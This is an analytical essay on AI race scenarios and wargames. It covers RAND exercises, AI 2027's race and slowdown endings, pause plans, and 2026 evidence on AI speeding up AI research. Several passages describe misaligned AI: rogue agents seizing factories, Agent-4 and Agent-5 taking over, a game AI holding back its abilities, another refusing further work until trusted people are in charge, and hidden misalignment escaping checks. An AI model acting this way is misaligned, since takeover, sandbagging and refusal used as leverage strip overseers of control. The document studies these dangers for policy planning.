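The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI at RAND, an American policy research organisation, has run hundreds of shorter exercises with no winner. In the two series described here, players advise the US President on an AI crisis. Nobody plays the leading company, so these exercises are better evidence about how a government would respond to such a company than about what the company would do.

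*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, players learn that China is starting a $200 billion programme to build human-level AI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American company says it has already built human-level AI and asks for direct government support.

Players had to decide whether to believe the company, and whether being first would give a country a lasting advantage. In response to the company's request, those who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American development or hindering China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

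The Robot Insurgency scenario, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in another *Infinite Potential* report, begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. If China was responsible, players wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan. If terrorists were, they wanted China to join a coalition against the terrorists. If an AI was acting alone, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They could not prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time, so they looked for steps that would help in every case, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centres.

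The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls, which have spread around the world and begun taking over factories. Players wanted to know what the agents were after and how to communicate with them. They also wanted a plan for finding and shutting down infected systems, and said the United States had not prepared one. Many pointed out that most AI experts work for private companies, so the government might need their help to understand the attack.

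If players' reactions are a guide, cooperation with China could depend on how quickly somebody proves that an AI acted alone. The leading company might be the only organisation able to prove it, and would have a reason to hesitate if the AI was its own.

RAND has since reported on two more series of exercises. Another *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a virus designed with AI. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe three exercises they ran for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Both series are mainly about accidents and misuse, so they add little on whether a leading company would slow down.

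### How far to trust the results

The people who play Intelligence Rising are not typical. Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the Effective Altruism community, many of whose members work on AI risk. Such players might be expected to be more cautious than real executives, which makes it more worrying that none of them delayed. But they played companies as they believed companies behave, so the result partly reflects what well-informed people expect from AI companies.

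Players usually made the Chinese government at least as careful about safety as the American one. The same problem makes this weak evidence about what Beijing would do, since most players came from Europe or the United States and were much less comfortable in Chinese roles.

The same three people designed the games, ran them and wrote the study. They filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games, so claims that something "usually" happened, or happened in "quite a few" games, are based partly on memory. They acknowledge these biases, and to limit them, a colleague who had not run any of the games organised the review, and each of the three wrote down their conclusions before comparing them. They would like other teams to build their own games and share the lessons. They also say they made AI progress in the game faster than they actually expected, and that by 2024 the faster pace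 had proved surprisingly accurate.

Referees have even more influence when an exercise has few fixed rules. One player of the AI Futures Project's game wished outcomes depended less on quick decisions by a busy referee. The player who compared the two games was not sure real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the exercise. If they are not, the AIs' easy win in the second game is much less informative.

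Small samples are less of a problem for the finding that nobody delayed. If all 43 games had reached that choice independently, zero delays would still be consistent with companies delaying up to about 7% of the time, which is a low rate. The larger uncertainty is whether real executives would behave like the players.

Nothing real is at stake in a game, and this could bias the results in either direction. Players should find it easier to be cautious, because shutting down an imaginary company loses them no money, but they can also take bigger gambles because nobody will die. RAND reduces the problem a little by inviting people who have done similar jobs. In the Robot Insurgency exercises, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, seven of them senior. Girven, one of RAND's organisers, says the goal is preparedness rather than prediction. That is a fair defence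 of using the exercises to reveal a missing plan, but not of using them to estimate how often leaders would race.

### What players do not know

A scenario's author knows whether the AI is aligned, but most players in an exercise have to guess. In one game, the Western AI was aligned and kept announcing that it was holding back its abilities. This horrified the other Western players, who took it as a sign of misalignment. The person playing the AI later explained that it had been trying to ensure a smooth transition. In another game, the American AI refused to improve AI any further until people it trusted were in charge of the companies. An author could invent either event, but would be less likely to be surprised by it or to misread it as the players did.

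Exercises can also put many people in the same position. *AI 2027* describes one committee vote, in October 2027, and its authors chose the result. A researcher could give many groups the same evidence about Agent-4, tell half of them that China is two months behind and the other half that it is a year behind, and count how many groups in each half vote to stop.

If 30% of groups stopped with the short lead and 60% with the long one, an experiment would need 84 sessions, 42 with each lead, to have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly twice as many sessions as the Intelligence Rising study covered but fewer than RAND has already run. Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends once they have enough runs of a single scenario.

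## Which assumptions decide each outcome

An author can run the same kind of experiment on paper by changing one assumption in a scenario and keeping the rest the same. This table lists the main assumptions, using the six questions from the first section.

| Scenario | How long is the lead? | Can people detect misalignment? | Can they fix it in time? | Are rivals' systems safe? | What does the government do? | Who controls the result? |
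|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's Magma | Long enough to delay 6 to 24 months | Perhaps, with audits and AI watchdogs | Uncertain | No | Little, but it may follow an agency's advice | Existing governments, Karnofsky hopes |
| Clymer's Magma | It may have none | Uncertain | Perhaps, if AIs can safely take over the research | Uncertain | Little, unless companies persuade it | Nobody has seized power, if the plan works |
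| Aschenbrenner's project | Two years, he hopes | Partly, but tests may be ambiguous | Probably, with AI researchers | Perhaps less safe | Takes charge | The President, with Congress and the courts as checks |
| *AI 2027*, race | Two months | They see warning signs but have no proof | Nobody tries hard enough | No | Backs the race | Misaligned AIs |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Two months, lost and then regained | Yes, by questioning separate versions | Yes, in a few months | No | Merges the companies | A committee of executives and officials |
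| Three-company variant | One month over American rivals, six over China | Only as a probability | Not in Agent-4 | One American system is, but China's is not | Shuts Agent-4 down | A US-led government on Earth, mostly AIs in space |
| Plan C | A few months | Officials see the danger coming | Probably not | Uncertain | Presses the leader to pause | A few executives and officials, if it works |
| Plan A | The leader gives it up | More easily, since research is public | Probably, in about ten years | All follow the same rules | Enforces a deal with China | Many companies and countries |

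The eight stories cover few of the possible combinations of assumptions. For example, none combines a two-year lead with an alignment problem that takes ten years to solve. *The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, is more systematic. CFG chose nine assumptions, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead and whether a reliable method of alignment exists. Each can be true or false, which gives 512 combinations.

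CFG then removed combinations that it considered inconsistent, implausible or unhelpful to policymakers. For instance, it ruled out an arms race in any world where AI cannot make AI research at least three times faster, because governments would have less reason to start one. It grouped the rest and developed five into full stories, from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion.

### A longer or shorter lead

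In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a two-month lead, the committee's vote is close, and either ending is plausible. A one-month lead would make the race ending more likely, because the committee would have less time to spare. The slowdown ending would still be possible, since OpenBrain regains its lead by taking over other companies' compute. But DeepCent would catch up in November, while the President was still arranging the merger, and a misaligned Chinese AI would be ahead for longer.

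If the leader were only a month ahead, Plan C would shrink to a few weeks, which might be enough time to question a suspect AI but probably not to replace it. Karnofsky's Magma would lose the months that most of its safety work depends on. The three-company story already assumes a one-month lead, and it works because the next company is also American. Plan A would hardly change, and a leader with only a month's lead to lose might be more willing to accept it.

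A two-year lead removes the best argument for continuing to use Agent-4, so the "race" ending would need another cause, such as members wanting to keep their own power. Such a lead also makes Aschenbrenner's project and Plan C much more promising. CFG thinks a lead of more than a year would make it easier for governments to intervene.

But a long lead makes it easier for the leader to abuse its power. If OpenBrain were two years ahead, no other company would have an AI that could test Agent-4, as Elara-3 does in the three-company story, or resist OpenBrain's owners.

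### Misalignment that is absent, visible or hidden

If Agent-4 had the goals OpenBrain intended, voting to continue would probably win the race for the United States without killing anyone. Voting to slow down would be worse, because it would replace a trustworthy AI with a weaker one and let a misaligned Chinese AI catch up.

Without misalignment, the case for a long delay is weaker, but Plan A would still have a purpose. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that losing control of AI is the first of five problems he wants to solve. The others, in order, are concentrated power, a third world war, lost jobs, and terrorists with biological weapons.

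If researchers had proof of misalignment that anyone could check, the race ending would be hard to sustain. OpenBrain could show it to the President, and American diplomats could show it to China. The slowdown ending and Plan C would start with more support, but people would still have to repair the AI.

Any plan that waits for evidence of misalignment fails if the misalignment stays hidden. OpenBrain would have no reason to hold a vote, so the slowdown ending would never begin. In the three-company story, Elara-3 might find nothing wrong with Agent-4. Plans A and C would do better, because officials in those stories stop when AI reaches a certain level of ability, whether or not the AI looks dangerous.

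OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), has proposed a rule of this kind in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Companies would compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Each company would promise not to go beyond a certain limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its AIs.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its AI became much better at research.

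### A repair that takes weeks or years

If a few weeks are enough to align an AI, the slowdown ending and Plan C have a good chance of preventing a takeover. Plan A would then delay superintelligence for years longer than alignment required. The race ending could still happen, because OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 only a little and stops looking for the fault instead of spending the weeks needed to fix it.

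If alignment takes years, the slowdown ending fails. By early 2028 OpenBrain would have a misaligned AI, an equally dangerous rival and no lead left. Plan C would bring the country back to the same decision a few months later. Aschenbrenner's two years might be enough if trustworthy AIs did most of the research, but he would need to know they were trustworthy before alignment was solved.

Only Plan A, or a shutdown that lasts, gives people enough time in this case. Larsen, who led the work on Plan A, says it also partly depends on both countries eventually being able to agree on whether model weights can be stolen. In the story, training resumes in January 2030 because both countries have become confident that they can prevent this theft. Larsen says the date is not essential, since the countries could stay paused for longer, but the pause has no clear end if they can never agree.

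### A rival with a safe system

In both endings of *AI 2027*, DeepCent's AI is misaligned. If it were loyal to China, the race ending would be less certain. A loyal AI would not secretly help Agent-5, and it might warn Beijing about what Agent-5 was doing. Agent-5 would still have more compute, so a warning might not stop it.

In the slowdown ending, much less would be at stake if DeepCent pulled ahead with a safe AI. Americans might live in a world that China controlled, but no AI would have taken over. Anyone who thinks this is much better than extinction has a stronger reason to stop Agent-4.

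OpenBrain's leaders would find it hard to know which case they were in. Companies often use similar methods, so evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned is also some evidence that DeepCent's AI is misaligned. The committee would be in a much better position if it could inspect DeepCent's AI, or if the safe rival were American, as in the three-company story.

### A passive or a competent government

A passive government would make little difference to the race ending, because OpenBrain would continue anyway. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain would stop Agent-4 but would not receive the other companies' compute, so DeepCent would probably stay ahead. Nobody would order Agent-4's shutdown in the three-company story, and Plans A and C could not begin. A passive government would affect Clymer's plan least, because Clymer expected little help from officials.

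A government can be competent without being cautious. Officials determined to beat China could secure the data centres, merge the companies and then race more effectively than OpenBrain could. Good security would make theft less likely, but even a well-run race could end with a misaligned AI.

A later government could also undo an earlier one's caution. Tom Davidson objects that Plan A creates "dry tinder", because the world builds an enormous amount of compute while regulations keep most of it out of research that would make AI more capable. If the regulations broke down, companies could quickly redirect the compute to that research, and the resulting intelligence explosion might be faster than the one Plan A prevented. Larsen suggests a version that limits the compute itself, which would sacrifice some economic growth to reduce the danger if the deal failed.

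### When a pause helps

The results a leader can expect from pausing alone depend on its own AI and its rival's. The table is based on the assumptions that the rival overtakes the leader unless the leader finishes its safety work first, and that whoever wins the race controls the outcome.

| Leader's AI | Rival's AI | Effect of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned, but the leader can fix it in time | Safe or misaligned | Prevents a takeover by the leader's AI |
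| Misaligned, and the leader cannot fix it in time | Safe | Prevents a takeover, but the rival wins |
| Misaligned, and the leader cannot fix it in time | Misaligned | Delays a takeover without preventing it |
| Safe | Misaligned | Makes things worse if the rival gets ahead |
| Safe | Safe | Affects only who wins |

The leader does not know which row it is in. Suppose the leader's AI has a chance p of being misaligned, the rival's has a chance q, and the leader has a chance f of finishing the necessary safety work before the rival passes it. If the leader continues, the risk of a takeover is p. If it pauses, the risk is (1 − f) × q. Pausing therefore reduces the risk when f is greater than 1 − p/q.

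If the two AIs are equally risky (p = q), any chance of finishing in time makes the pause worthwhile. If the leader thinks its own AI is 20% likely to be misaligned and its rival's 60%, it should pause only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of finishing in time. The formula includes only the risk of an AI takeover, so a leader that also fears its rival's values would want a higher chance than this.

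### Assumptions the scenarios share

Except for Karnofsky's, the scenarios in the table rely heavily on AI making AI research much faster. This is why a few weeks matter so much to OpenBrain, and why Plan A limits AI research instead of only testing finished products. Without this speedup, a company that lost the lead in June might regain it by December, and a mistaken vote would be easier to correct. Being passed by a rival would also do less damage, though a slower pace would not always give the leader more time before that happened.

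Plan A also relies on the assumption that compute strongly affects that speed-up. Larsen's best guess is that cutting research compute tenfold would make the intelligence explosion six times slower, and he is 80% confident that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, a secret project with a hundredth of the compute would go through its intelligence explosion 36 times more slowly, or about 12 to 64 times more slowly across his range. Inspectors could have years or decades to find the project, depending on which figure is right.

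Most of the scenarios also treat the race as one decisive contest. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project quotes the writer Gwern, who doubts that people who want to win have thought about what would come next. Gwern imagines the United States building human-level AI first and China having its own within a year. The United States could use that year to hack Chinese projects, threaten air strikes, sell China the technology or enjoy faster economic growth. If it took no action that stopped China, coming first might decide very little.

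In *AI 2027*, superintelligence follows within months and gives its owner enormous power. The assumption that one contest settles everything therefore also depends on the intelligence explosion. If progress stayed slow, several countries would have time to copy one another's AIs and build defences against them, as Buterin suggested.

In the scenarios, governments also tend to pursue their interests. A reader of *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* thought this assumption was a serious mistake. The reader pointed to American tariffs and inconsistent export controls, and argued that a public insult from Xi Jinping could greatly change US policy on AI even if neither country's interests had changed. If so, a president might reject a deal that was good for America, or accept one that no forecaster had expected.

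### How much AI was speeding up research in 2026

Companies reported very different effects in late 2026. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but people were still involved.

By the end of November, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), Google DeepMind was attributing Gemini's recent gains to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. AI agents already controlled some of the compute used to develop new models. This description is hard to reconcile completely with the company's earlier account, but the agents may have improved the models without making the whole research process much faster.

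The evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect. After an 11-week investigation, METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers studied internal test results, compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup.

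The size of the speed-up depends on how METR analyses the tests. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times if it includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers go faster.

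Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the speed-up compounds. She also thought Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is crossed when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase. Anthropic had said only that it might cross the threshold imminently.

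Another explanation for the change at Anthropic is a new way of training. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the AI commentator nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that increase. Anthropic may have had the same improvement a year later. Each company sped up once, and its progress was roughly steady before and after. On this view, the doubling need not lead to another.

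Davidson thinks METR's report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but is less sure that an intelligence explosion will follow. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the process into three steps: a more capable AI does more research, this work must speed up the whole research effort, and that effort must produce another more capable AI. Anthropic's experience suggests that the first step is stronger than Davidson had thought. But a shortage of compute for experiments could still weaken the second, and Davidson calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

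A small difference in the strength of this loop can have a large effect. Suppose AI must go through six equal improvements to become superintelligent, and the first takes six months. If each improvement then takes 20% less time than the one before, all six take about 22 months, and the sixth takes about two. If each takes 20% more time than the one before because good ideas get harder to find, all six take about five years, and the sixth takes about 15 months. Only the first case is an intelligence explosion, although AI helps with the research in both.

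Some discoveries help only when companies train very large models, so the process could also slow if compute stopped growing. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes small models 1.1 times as efficient and large ones 4 times. Davidson expects the overall effect to be small, because companies probably measure the value of new methods every few months and would already have accounted for most of it.

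OpenAI's data on pretraining loss show the sharpest change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) uses OpenAI's results for 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

The sudden improvement at OpenAI does not mean that AI makes its research seven times faster. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argued that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described its model Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together at once. If so, the improvement could be ordinary human research that arrived late, followed by rapid growth in model size. gw thought METR should have ruled out this explanation before looking for a more dramatic one.

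The earlier, slower period is also misleading. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss, even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training, which loss does not measure. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, but OpenAI has admitted that its sample of text was small.

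By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI was speeding up some companies' research, and weaker evidence that the speed-up would compound. If the speed-up stays near twofold, a leader that pauses for two months misses about four months of progress at the old pace, and could probably catch up again. If it compounds, the leader may soon face a choice like the one in *AI 2027*, where a month of research equals years of human work.

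### What a scenario can prove

The AI Futures Project defends writing plans out in detail, which it calls scenario scrutiny, because doing so exposes problems that a general argument can hide. For example, a law that made AI companies pay for any harm their systems cause might stop a company from selling an unsafe product in 2026. But in October 2027, when OpenBrain must choose between using a possibly misaligned AI and losing to China, the threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to affect the decision much, since there may be no court left to hear the case if an AI takes over.

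The group accepts that the law could be useful in other situations, such as when a criminal misuses an AI and the courts still work. The law's supporters should then describe a future in which it makes a difference, and ask how likely that future is and how much they had to distort their usual forecast to reach it.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that anyone who expects the world to muddle through should describe what that would look like, and suggested that it might look like *AI 2027*.

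The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint in a builder's bid. A city can reasonably reject a builder who submits no blueprint, but it should not hire every builder who submits one. Similarly, a plan is in trouble if nobody can write a plausible story in which it works, but having such a story means only that the plan has passed a minimum test.

That test does not show that the story is likely. The group acknowledges that detail can make authors too confident while they are still confused about parts they passed over. Detail can also make a chain of uncertain events seem more likely than it is, because each event follows naturally from the one before.

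Suppose a story about a successful pause needs these six events. Each probability assumes that the earlier events happened, and all the numbers are invented.

| Event | Chance |
|---|---|
| Officials recognise the danger in time | 90% |
| The leader agrees to stop | 70% |
| Nobody steals its best system | 80% |
| No rival passes it during the pause | 70% |
| Researchers find out what is wrong with the AI | 80% |
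| The repair works | 60% |

Each event is more likely than not, but the chance that all six happen is only about 17% (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6). If the author adds that researchers find the fault by reading the AI's written reasoning, which is how they would find it half the time, the chance of the exact story falls to about 8%. Readers may still find the longer version more convincing, because they can picture how the researchers succeed.

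But multiplying the steps of one story can also underestimate the chance of success, because there may be other ways to succeed. If the leader refuses to stop, a court or Congress might force it to. If people can find another way forward half the time when one of the six steps fails, the chance of success rises to about 44%. The same applies to disasters. The precise events of *AI 2027*'s race ending are very unlikely, but many other sequences could end in an AI takeover.

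Writing several scenarios helps show which assumptions decide the outcome. The AI Futures Project wants scenarios with different starting points and thinks even a one-page scenario is better than none. GO-Science, the British government's science office, combined six major uncertainties into five futures in *AI Scenarios 2030*, and expects the real future to include parts of each. It left out any action by the UK government so that officials can add a policy and see what it changes. Someone could test Plan A in the same way by starting it in a world where AI progress had stalled, or where China was ahead.
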